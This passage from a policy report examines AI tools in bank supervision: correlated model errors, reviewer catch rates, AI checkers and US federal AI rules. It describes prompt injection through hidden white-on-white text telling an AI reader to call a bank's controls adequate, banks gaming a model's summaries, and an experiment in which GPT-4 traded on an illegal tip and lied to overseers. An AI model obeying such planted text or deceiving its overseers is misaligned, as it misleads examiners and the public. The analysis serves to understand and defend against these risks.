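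Most of this evidence comes from quiz-like questions with planted hints, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for bank examinations. But examination files contain plenty of natural hints. Suppose a tool drafts a finding about the bank's commercial property lending from a file that also records last year's downgrade. The draft might cite loan concentrations when the finding was mostly based on the old downgrade, and an examiner would see no sign of this. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a test that could help. The tester changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. An agency could run this test by changing the loan figures in a copy of the file.

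The reason an AI tool gives for a finding can be sound even if it isn't what led the tool to that finding. If the loan files support the finding, what prompted the draft may not matter much to the bank. It matters more to the manager who reviews the tool's work, because a well-argued draft is no longer good evidence of how well the tool judges banks.

### Recusal and secrecy

Examiners must step aside from examining a bank if they have a financial interest in it. An AI model owns no shares, but the company that supplies it may earn far more from banks than from their regulator. CGAP notes that AI and cloud services are concentrated in a few companies, and that if a regulator and the firms it supervises share a supplier, one cyberattack, outage or data breach could affect them all.

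A regulator may also oversee its own AI supplier. US banking agencies can examine services that outside companies perform for banks, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act puts critical technology suppliers to financial firms under direct oversight. An agency could go easy on a supplier it can't readily replace. This seems more likely than a supplier tilting a model in favour of its bank customers, which is possible in theory but would be risky and hard to hide. A rule about an individual examiner's shares doesn't address the agency's conflict of interest, which belongs to the agency as a whole.

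Sharing a model can be a problem even if the bank and the regulator are both honest. If a bank writes its risk report with a model and the regulator reviews the report with the same one, the review may miss the same risks as the report. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, particularly when the models come from the same developer, and noted the implications for using one language model to judge another's work.

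Recusal works for people because a colleague can take over the file, but an agency may have no second model ready. The Systemic Risk Centre article says that commercial systems carry a significant chance of leaks, while a high-performing in-house system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. As a compromise, it suggests that authorities work with suppliers in their own jurisdiction. This would give them more control over the data, but a local supplier may well have local banks as customers too.

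Secrecy rules have a similar gap because they are mostly aimed at staff who disclose information without permission. If an outside company hosts the model, ordinary use sends confidential supervisory information outside the agency's systems. CGAP adds that prompts can leak. A question about one bank's liquidity could reveal that the regulator is worried about that bank, even if no document gets out.

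Limits on later employment don't apply to software, but they still matter for the people who build it. A data scientist who moves to a bank may know what the tool flags at every firm. The one-year US restriction described earlier covers senior examiners dedicated to one bank, so it probably wouldn't apply to the data scientist.

### One model and 400 banks

Suppose an agency rates 400 banks each year and gets 5% of the ratings wrong on average. The expected number of errors is 400 × 0.05 = 20 whether a few hundred examiners or a single model does the work, but how far the actual number can stray from 20 depends on which of them does it.

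If the errors at any two banks have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the total number of errors is:

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Here *n* is the number of banks and *p* is the error rate. The part before the square brackets would be the variance if errors were independent. The part inside the brackets increases the variance to account for the fact that an error at one bank tends to come with errors at the other 399. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the result.

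| Correlation between errors at two banks | Expected errors | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 95 | 9.7 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 398 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1,535 | 39 |

If errors were independent, the agency would make about 11 to 29 errors in most years. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is almost twice the average. Because the number of errors can't fall below zero, a spread this wide means many years with few errors and some with a great many. For example, a model that gets every bank right in about four years out of five, and about 96 banks wrong in the other year, would produce almost exactly the figures in the last row.

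An agency that tested this model in a good year would find nothing wrong. In the bad year, the model's errors might lead the agency to impose undeserved restrictions on 96 banks or to overlook 96 weak banks at the same time. Overlooking weak banks is probably worse for financial stability, particularly if they share the weakness that the model missed.

The usual safeguards would also be less effective at detecting errors with a common cause. A bank that appeals knows only its own case, and secrecy rules stop it from comparing ratings with other banks. A manager who reviews one draft in ten might find nine or ten of the errors and treat them as unrelated. But once someone identifies the common cause, the errors are easier to fix, since correcting one model is much quicker than retraining hundreds of examiners.

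The value of 0.2 is an assumption for illustration. Human errors are not fully independent either, because examiners share manuals, training and managers. If the state agencies that Agarwal and colleagues compared with federal ones were too lenient, they were too lenient at many banks at once. An agency needs to know how much more correlated the tool's errors are than its examiners'. Small differences matter, since raising the correlation from 0.01 to 0.05 doubles the standard deviation in the table.

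More banks would not solve the problem. As the number of banks grows, the standard deviation as a share of all banks shrinks towards zero if errors are independent, but never falls below about 10% if their correlation is 0.2. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar result for AI agents that share one underlying model: adding agents cannot reduce the risk from the shared model below a certain level. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are also illustrative, but the result follows from the agents' shared dependence rather than from any particular number.

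Using several models helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because the vote included weaker models and an agency may not know in advance which model will be best. Even so, agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately.

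This also makes rotation less effective for AI tools. A new examiner-in-charge brings a fresh view of a bank, but a new model may make many of the same errors as the old one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found higher correlations among more accurate models and among those from the same developer, so upgrading to the same supplier's next version is a poor substitute for assigning a new examiner. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that authorities may need to run several AI systems, but warn that conflicting results also cause problems. Those conflicts could still be useful because they show an examiner where to look.

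### Firms that learn what the tool flags

Banks have long studied what their examiners look for. If the examiner-in-charge cares about property appraisals, the bank will have its appraisals in order. But examiners differ and change assignments, and a good one may become suspicious of a file that looks too neat. An AI tool tends to treat similar inputs alike at every bank, so a trick that works at one bank will probably work at others until the agency changes the tool.

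Danielsson and Uthemann connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. They point to the capital rules before the 2008 crisis, when failing institutions' reported capital gave no sign of trouble. A supervisory tool could lose its value in the same way. The NCUA's tool queries Call Report items outside a predicted range, so a credit union could gradually learn where the range ends and report figures just inside it. A bank with access to the same commercial language model as its regulator could run its policy documents through the model and rewrite them until the summary contained no concerns before submitting them.

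Firms may change their behaviour in response to a tool even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. CGAP cites research by Degryse and colleagues on the Central Bank of Brazil, whose suptech revealed inconsistencies in banks' risk reports. The banks responded by tightening credit to less creditworthy businesses, which hurt those borrowers, although the central bank had not required any change in risk-taking. The central bank might regard some of this as a success, but the case suggests that a tool's test results can become out of date once the agency starts using it, because banks then behave differently.

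Outsiders can also "poison" a model by corrupting the data it learns from. CGAP suggests randomised audits and regular changes to the features a model uses. These measures make gaming harder but also make supervision less predictable for honest banks. The OCC could publish its manual on findings with little risk of gaming, but publishing the exact signals behind a risk model would show banks how to avoid them.

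Documents can carry a more direct attack, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the document as text and can't reliably keep the two apart, so words in the document that look like an instruction may change what the model does. For example, a document could contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, for any AI reader to report that the bank's controls are adequate. The tool would process the instruction even though the examiner wouldn't see it.

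CGAP mentions prompt injection as a risk for generative AI tools that outsiders can use directly. An internal tool that reads submitted files is vulnerable too, because outsiders write the files and can hide instructions in them. Some files come from borrowers, appraisers or consultants, so the bank may not know about the hidden text. A bank that planted it would risk prosecution in the United States, where corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime. That may deter banks, but it doesn't help the tool detect hidden instructions. Examiners have no equivalent rule because they already know not to obey the documents they read.

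### Agents and the limits of authority

Rules on delegated authority rely on officials to know the limits of their authority and usually respect them. An examiner may be technically able to open an unrelated bank's file but leave it alone because the rules forbid it. An AI agent with the same access might open the file if that helped it complete its task.

Telling an agent about the limit does not guarantee that it will comply. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, who told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal stock tip. The model traded on the tip and lied to its human overseers. The problem is not confined to GPT-4, which is now an old model. Kurshan and colleagues write that AI agents have shown they can develop unethical strategies on their own, including deception.

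This is mostly a future risk for supervision, since the Federal Reserve's supervision division lists no tool that takes such actions. It would matter most where an agency can't undo the result, such as when an agent emails a confidential rating to the wrong firm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but their proof assumes a reviewer can't stop the action in time. That assumption might not hold if an official had to approve every email first. Without such a check, the files and systems an agent can access matter more than the instructions in its manual.

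### The case for treating people and software alike

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that AI should be judged by whether it works better than the human process, and that neither has to be perfect. Government already depends on algorithms, they say, in officials' heads and in administrative procedures, and these are arguably more complex and open to abuse than digital ones. Officials get tired, forget things and have biases, including racial prejudice. Groups of officials fall into groupthink or leave the work to others. Coglianese's report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, also lists susceptibility to "overpersuasion".

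The argument is strong in bank supervision. An examiner who calls a bank's management weak may be rationalising a bad meeting, and no one can inspect the examiner's brain to find out. Human examiners have differed systematically between agencies, given reputation risk ratings that did not help forecast failures, and delayed for months at Silicon Valley Bank. If a tool would do better, a rule that excludes it will keep a worse process in place. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) says that people often prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them. Some of the caution about AI in supervision may come from that preference rather than from evidence.

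This argument could easily lead to the view that rules should be neutral about technology. The law would require findings to be accurate, impartial and supported by evidence, whether a person or a program produced them. Neutral rules don't become obsolete with each new kind of software, and they give an agency no reason to relabel its AI to avoid stricter rules. They also avoid holding a tool to a standard that no examiner meets.

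Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject two common arguments for automation as far too optimistic. One is that people decide so badly that machines can do better, and the other is that machines will improve human decisions. They argue that human and machine decision-making are not readily compatible, so combining them may not bring out the best of both. Their essay concerns decisions about people, so it is more relevant to an SEC case against a trader than to a bank's rating.

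Coglianese and Lai's own conditions are a better guide for bank supervision. They want officials to decide case by case, and to use digital algorithms only where the basic preconditions hold and the algorithms would bring a demonstrable improvement. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version of their argument, says the goals must be clear. Predicting an item in a Call Report easily meets that condition, since the agency can compare the prediction with the corrected figure. The goal is much less clear when an agency must decide whether weak lending controls "could reasonably be expected" to cause material harm, and the OCC and FDIC deliberately left the underlying standards of prudence to examiners' judgement.

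Comparing average performance isn't enough either. In the example of 400 banks, the examiners and the model have the same error rate, but the model's worst year could be far worse than the examiners'. A fair comparison would include the spread of errors as well as the average. To estimate that spread, an agency would need years of data on both its tools and its examiners.

The neutral view is still right that examiners and AI tools should meet the same standards. A weak finding is no better because a person wrote it, and regulators shouldn't demand perfection from software when they don't get it from examiners. But people and software fail in different ways, so the same standard may need different safeguards. For example, a ban on owning bank shares has no effect on a language model, because it can't own shares.

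### Which controls carry over

Controls on the content of a conclusion work best for AI tools because they don't depend on who or what produced it, while controls on personal motives work worst.

| Control on examiners | Does it work for an AI tool? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold for a finding | Transfers | The evidence must support the finding, whoever or whatever drafted it. |
| Numerical limits on adjusting a score | Transfers | A cap of one or two notches restricts software as well as people. |
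| Examination manuals | Needs changing | A tool may keep following patterns in old findings after the manual changes. |
| Training and commissioning | Needs changing | A test result may not hold for unusual banks or after a software update. |
| Limits on delegated authority | Needs changing | An agent may ignore a written limit if it has the technical access to do so. |
| Written reasons | Needs changing | The stated reasons may leave out what produced the answer. |
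| Senior review of drafts | Needs changing | A reviewer who relies on the same tool may miss the same errors. |
| Rotation | Needs changing | A replacement model may share the old one's blind spots. |
| Financial interests and recusal | Needs changing | The conflict lies with the supplier or the agency, and there may be no other model to take over. |
| Confidentiality | Needs changing | Data can reach a supplier without any employee breaking a rule. |
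| Limits on later employment | No equivalent | Software doesn't change jobs, though the people who build it do. |
| Deterrence through discipline | No equivalent | Software has no career, money or liberty to lose, so only the people responsible for it can be deterred. |

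## How much protection does human approval of an AI output give?

The assurance regulators give most often about their AI is that a person makes the final decision. Officials at the US agencies told GAO as much. Vero (2024), in *The use of AI technology for banking supervision*, a set of slides from the ECB's suptech section, gives the same division of labour for generative AI: the AI drafts and suggests, while ECB staff "review and approve the work" and "make final decisions". Neither source says how many errors this catches. That depends on what the official sees and when, and at least four different arrangements fit the description:

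- An official approves every output before the agency uses it.
- An official reviews a sample of outputs, and the rest go through unread.
- An official handles only the cases that the tool flags, or those where the tool reports low confidence.
- An official reaches a view first and then sees the AI's answer.

### What experiments on reviewers have found

Most research concerns people who approve or reject each output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents. The mildest policies restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, others let officials depart from the algorithm's advice, and the strictest required "meaningful" human review. Green concluded that people could not reliably do any of the jobs the policies gave them. He also argued that the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifted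 the blame to junior staff. The research he relied on predates today's language models, and much of it concerned numerical scores, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, which give a reviewer little to check.

Other experiments suggest that officials are more selective about the advice they accept. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A later experiment with civil servants found neither automation bias nor this selective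 acceptance. It took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system selectively trusted and followed advice that matched their professional intuition, and that explanations made no difference to their trust. An examiner who already distrusts a bank's managers might similarly approve a weak draft finding against them.

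*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. Many of the stronger results came from paid online workers with no stake in the answer. These findings are encouraging for examiners, but the studies are few and their tasks vary considerably.

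*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best recent tests with a language model. The researchers built an assistant for debt collection cases in which the defendant has not responded. It recommends whether a case meets each legal requirement and cites the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students who had it were right about 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

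Students who used the assistant were only slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. For example, the assistant correctly judged whether the debtor's address had proper evidence in 89% of cases, and students who used it did so in 92%. The students scored one to three percentage points higher than the assistant on six of the seven requirements and two points lower on the other. These differences could easily be due to chance.

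Two experiments come from financial authorities. In one, at the Federal Reserve Board, three analysts answered questions about large European banks using the banks' public reports (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025, *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*). Without AI, the analysts matched a research team's vetted answers 52.9% of the time. They scored 58.9% when they had to accept an AI tool's first answer, and 65.9% when they could question the tool further or open the documents. Some of that last gain may come from familiarity, since they had seen the same questions at least two weeks earlier. The analyst who knew the subject best scored 72.9% alone but 66.7% with AI and freedom to check. With only three analysts, this drop may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that expertise protects a reviewer.

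*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. On questions about an insurer's solvency report, staff with generative AI scored 17% higher and finished in 33 minutes instead of 50. On data analysis, they scored 12% lower. They also did worse on questions that required gathering information from across the report, which is closer to an examiner's work than looking up one fact. The trial used GPT-4o, now an old model, and staff chose which of the two tasks to do.

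Staff did not have to approve or reject AI-drafted findings in either trial. No published experiment appears to have tested bank examiners on this task, so any estimate of how well they would do it has to rely on evidence from other professions.

### From catch rate to error rate

Two numbers determine how much a reviewer helps. One is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer catches, *c*. The other is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns, *w*. If the tool's own error rate is *e*, then:

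final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

In the earlier example of 400 banks, 5% of the ratings, or 20, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors fixes 8 and leaves 12. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 380 correct ratings, that adds 7.6 errors on average. The total is then 19.6, or 4.9%, so the agency has paid for 400 reviews and reduced the number of errors by less than one. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors, with the same rate of wrong overturns, would bring the error rate down to 2.9%.

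The result also depends on how good the tool is. The table keeps wrong overturns at 2%.

| Tool's error rate | Final rate if the reviewer catches 40% | Final rate if the reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Review greatly improves a poor tool but can make a very good one worse. Reviewers who come to trust a good tool may overturn fewer of its outputs, which would reduce the harm shown in the last row, but they may also catch fewer of its remaining errors. The formula also gives all errors equal weight. An agency might reasonably accept a few unjustified criticisms, which banks can contest, to catch one weak bank that the tool rated as sound.

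A catch rate of 40% is not too pessimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs, the reviewer must catch 38% of the tool's errors to offset the ones they introduce. At a 30% catch rate, review would raise the error rate from 5% to 5.4%.

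### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An agency can test its reviewers by planting errors in AI drafts and counting how many they correct. Staff who aren't reviewers would take closed examination files where the right answer is known and alter the AI's drafts, perhaps by changing a figure or deleting the mention of a lending concentration. They would mix these drafts into ordinary work without telling reviewers which ones were altered, and remove every planted error before anything reaches a bank. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because a reviewer who finds one in every third draft will probably start looking harder.

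If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 0.07, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. The break-even point of 38% falls inside that range, so this agency can't tell from 50 planted errors whether its review removes more errors than it creates. With 200 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about seven points.

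The test also needs correct drafts, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. When the tool is wrong 5% of the time, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so one extra percentage point of wrong overturns cancels out 19 points of catch rate. An agency that reports only how many planted errors its staff caught therefore omits the rate that affects the result more. If reviewers wrongly overturn 4 of 200 correct drafts, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. The catch rate needed to break even could then be as low as 10% or as high as 95%.

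Reviewers detect large errors more easily than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They often recognized that a rating was wrong but did not change their own. An agency should therefore test its examiners with planted errors of different sizes and score their final decisions, because an examiner who doubts a draft but still signs it lets the error through.

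### Workload and skill

A catch rate holds only for the working conditions in which the agency measured it. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied have about four minutes to check each debt collection case against more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the researchers found six with defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had not rejected any of the six. The attorneys worked without the assistant, so AI did not cause these errors. The law students in the experiment had up to ten minutes per case, so their results probably overstate how much the same assistant would help reviewers who have only four.

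*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when checking is worth the time. In its example, a lookup takes 3 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine lines of a company's statement takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 4.5% (27 ÷ 600 minutes). In a test, an AI reviewer caught a third of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine.

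A busy examiner faces much the same choice. The more reliable the tool, the less sense it makes to check any one draft thoroughly, so the remaining errors get through. The examiner may also undervalue checking because the bank or the deposit insurance fund bears most of the cost of a mistake. If the agency responds to faster drafting by giving each examiner more banks, examiners lose the time they could have spent checking.

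Loss of skill is slower and harder to see. If a tool always writes the first draft, new examiners get less practice at forming a view from the documents, and eventually fewer people in the agency can tell when a draft is wrong. None of the experiments above measured this.

There is better evidence that the value of assistance changes over time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that AI assistance stopped helping people as they improved with practice, and that the versions that steered them towards an answer became harmful. Testing a tool only when it is new is therefore not enough.

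### Cases that nobody looks at

When examiners review only flagged cases, even perfect examiners can't correct what the tool fails to flag. Suppose an agency supervises 400 banks, 30 of which have a serious weakness, and the tool flags 60 banks, including 24 of the 30. Examiners can clear the 36 false alarms, but nothing prompts them to open the files of the other six weak banks. The agency's review statistics would still look excellent, because every case that reached an examiner got a careful decision.

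Some systems use the AI's confidence to choose which cases people review. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 AI-written sentences and had people judge the 280 on which an AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the fact-checker alone to 89.3%, because people did better than the fact-checker on those 280. But the fact-checker's accuracy rates imply that it made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280. More than half were in sentences where its confidence was higher, which no person would have seen.

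Sampling can reach unflagged cases, but a small sample catches few errors. If a tool gets 5% of its ratings wrong, an examiner who reviews 40 of 400 ratings and catches 40% of the errors among them will find 0.8 errors on average, and none nearly half the time. Sampling is more useful for measuring a tool's error rate than for correcting its errors, particularly if the agency draws the sample from unflagged cases and doesn't tell examiners what the tool concluded.

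An examiner who reads every draft can still miss omissions, because a summary that leaves out a bank's liquidity problem may contain no false statement. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may be no worse at spotting omissions, but both rates were low. To find an omission, the examiner has to go back to the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

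### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Examiners who record their own view before seeing the AI tool's output can't simply adopt the tool's view. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which recording a view first reduced over-reliance. It may also keep examiners' errors more independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who worked from the same AI critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI critique may have pulled the scores together, although four people are far too few to be sure.

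The AI can then serve as a second opinion. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), researchers used language models to double-check their own decisions about which studies to include in a review. The models flagged some human mistakes that would have left out relevant evidence, but the paper does not establish how much other teams would gain.

This approach saves no time, since the examiner does the whole job before consulting the AI. It also doesn't prevent selective acceptance. The Dutch police officers followed advice that matched their own views, and an examiner who has already committed to a view may be even less willing to accept a correct warning. An agency could limit this approach to ratings and serious findings, plus a random share of routine cases to keep examiners in practice.

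Regulators could also show examiners the tool's evidence without its conclusion. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence score, but not when they saw only the search results and selected evidence. When people had only this evidence to help them on low-confidence cases, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. The participants were online workers, so experts may respond differently. The Federal Reserve's search engine for examiners already does something similar by returning original documents.

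### A second AI as the checker

The Federal Reserve Board's 2025 compliance plan proposes using "supervisor and evaluator agents" to help detect inaccurate or fabricated content in AI output. It includes no test results for these agents. The plan also promises that experts will evaluate "AI use cases" before use, which could mean that they approve a tool once rather than read each output.

AI checkers can find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so these catch rates alone can't show whether a checker would lower the final error rate. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in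 AI checks of clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy, including new prompts and more votes, did not make the checks detect omissions well enough to be usable.

*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models at the time rarely flagged errors in correct statements but were poor at identifying incorrect entries, especially when a statement contained several.

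A checker can also fail on large files. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro could find planted errors in academic papers. It found 50% when it read one document at a time but only 2.8% in large batches. Its output did not disclose that it had failed to process everything, and included made-up errors, such as a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers. A bank examination can involve over 1,000 documents, so an agency would need to test its checker on files of that size.

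How much a second AI adds depends heavily on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose each tool misjudges 5% of banks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of banks, or one in 400. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share is:

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is each tool's error rate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so the ten gave only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, both tools would be wrong on the same 1.25% of banks, or five in 400. The judges were not assessing banks, so an agency would have to measure the correlation for its own tools.

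Buying the checker from another supplier may not help much. The two tools could still have the same underlying architecture, which also makes shared errors more likely, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. The tools may also share a faulty input. If the search step misses a document, a checker that receives only the search results cannot detect the omission. An instruction hidden in a bank's file could also mislead both models.

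A check that works differently from the AI tool is less likely to make the same errors. The court assistant in Worledge and colleagues' study uses ordinary text matching to confirm that each quotation appears in the case file, and discards any that it can't find. A simple program could compare every figure in a draft finding with the bank's Call Report. Such checks should catch invented quotations and miscopied numbers while taking almost none of examiners' time, but they can't show whether a genuine quotation supports the finding.

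## What controls have regulators put on their own AI so far?

Human approval catches only some of an AI tool's errors, so much depends on what the agency does before anyone uses the tool and what it checks afterwards. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets common rules on this for US federal agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it on 3 April 2025. It applies to independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve Board, the FDIC, the OCC and the SEC, which an earlier executive order on government AI had left out.

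### What M-25-21 requires

The memo's definition of AI includes generative AI and does not exclude models for being simple, so it would cover a basic statistical model fitted to past bank failures. It would not cover a formula whose rules officials wrote entirely by hand. The memo also applies when an agency uses AI to carry out an enforcement action.

Every agency must publish a list of its AI uses, but the strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

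- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of an individual or entity
- an individual or entity's access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- an individual or entity's access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including information that the government has marked as sensitive.

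For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the tool before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
3. Monitor the tool in use, including for changes to the tool, its data or its setting.
4. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
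5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular tool if following the practice would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

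Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The Federal Reserve has listed its model for predicting adverse outcomes at banks as a pilot since October 2019. That would be hard to describe as a limited duration, but the model doesn't need the exemption as long as the Board classifies it as not high-impact.

Banks can't enforce any of these controls, even if they suspect their regulator of skipping a test, because the memo creates no rights for the public.

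The September 2026 executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" did not change these duties. The order does not require agencies to alter earlier regulations or other historical documents, according to the text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. M-25-21 uses the statutory definition of AI. The new term covers the same technologies as that definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

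OMB does not appear to have amended the memo since. When the Department of Homeland Security revised its own AI directive in September 2026, it still took its definition of high-impact AI from M-25-21, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition. If Congress adopted one, the memo's coverage would probably change too.

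### Would a bank's rating count as high-impact?

OMB lists 15 groups of uses that it presumes to be high-impact, from medical diagnosis to decisions about public benefits. The list does not mention bank supervision. The closest entry is probably the one on law enforcement, which includes identifying criminal suspects and might cover some of the SEC's work on insider trading.

An agency must explain in writing why a use on the list is not high-impact, but it does not have to do so for uses that are not on the list. The Federal Reserve Board could therefore mark all 21 entries from its supervision division as not high-impact without giving a reason for any of them.

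A use that isn't on the list can still meet the general definition, which covers effects on entities, such as banks, as well as people. Suppose an AI tool proposes a CAMELS rating for the bank in the earlier example and the examiners adopt it. Besides the higher insurance premium and blocked mergers, a very poor rating generally means that the bank can borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window only on less favourable terms. These effects are clearly material, and some of them concern access to insurance, credit or critical government resources, so there is a strong case that the tool would be high-impact.

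The case is weaker for a supervisory finding. A finding about the bank's lending controls may cost it a lot of money, but it doesn't directly affect anything listed in the definition. It could do so later by contributing to a lower rating. Every finding also arguably affects critical infrastructure, since the US government classes financial services as such. But OMB probably did not intend that reading, because it would cover almost any AI that contributed to a bank regulator's decisions. A model that only helps to choose which banks to examine closely fits the definition even less well.

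Whether a tool is high-impact also depends on what "a principal basis" means. Regulators told GAO that AI was not their sole source of input, but a tool can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one. OMB says AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. It also accepts that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result, but it sets no threshold between the two.

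An agency could measure a tool's influence by having some examiners rate a set of banks without seeing the tool's output, then comparing their ratings with those of examiners who saw it. If the ratings hardly differ, the tool probably has little influence on them. Frequent agreement between examiners and the tool would not by itself prove influence, since both might be right.

Other parts of the government have read the phrase narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably not high-impact, even though pre-employment screening is on OMB's list. If a listed use can avoid the high-impact label this easily, an unlisted one such as rating banks probably will too. The FDIC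 told GAO that it might use AI to score essays in job applications, which is closer to the uses on OMB's list than rating banks is.

Even if an agency classified a rating tool as high-impact, the minimum practices would not fit banks very well. The definition of high-impact refers to individuals and entities, but the practice on appeals refers only to individuals. Read literally, that practice would help a trader whom the SEC accuses of insider trading but not a bank with a wrong rating. The bank would have to rely on whatever appeals the agency already offers.

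### The agencies' compliance plans

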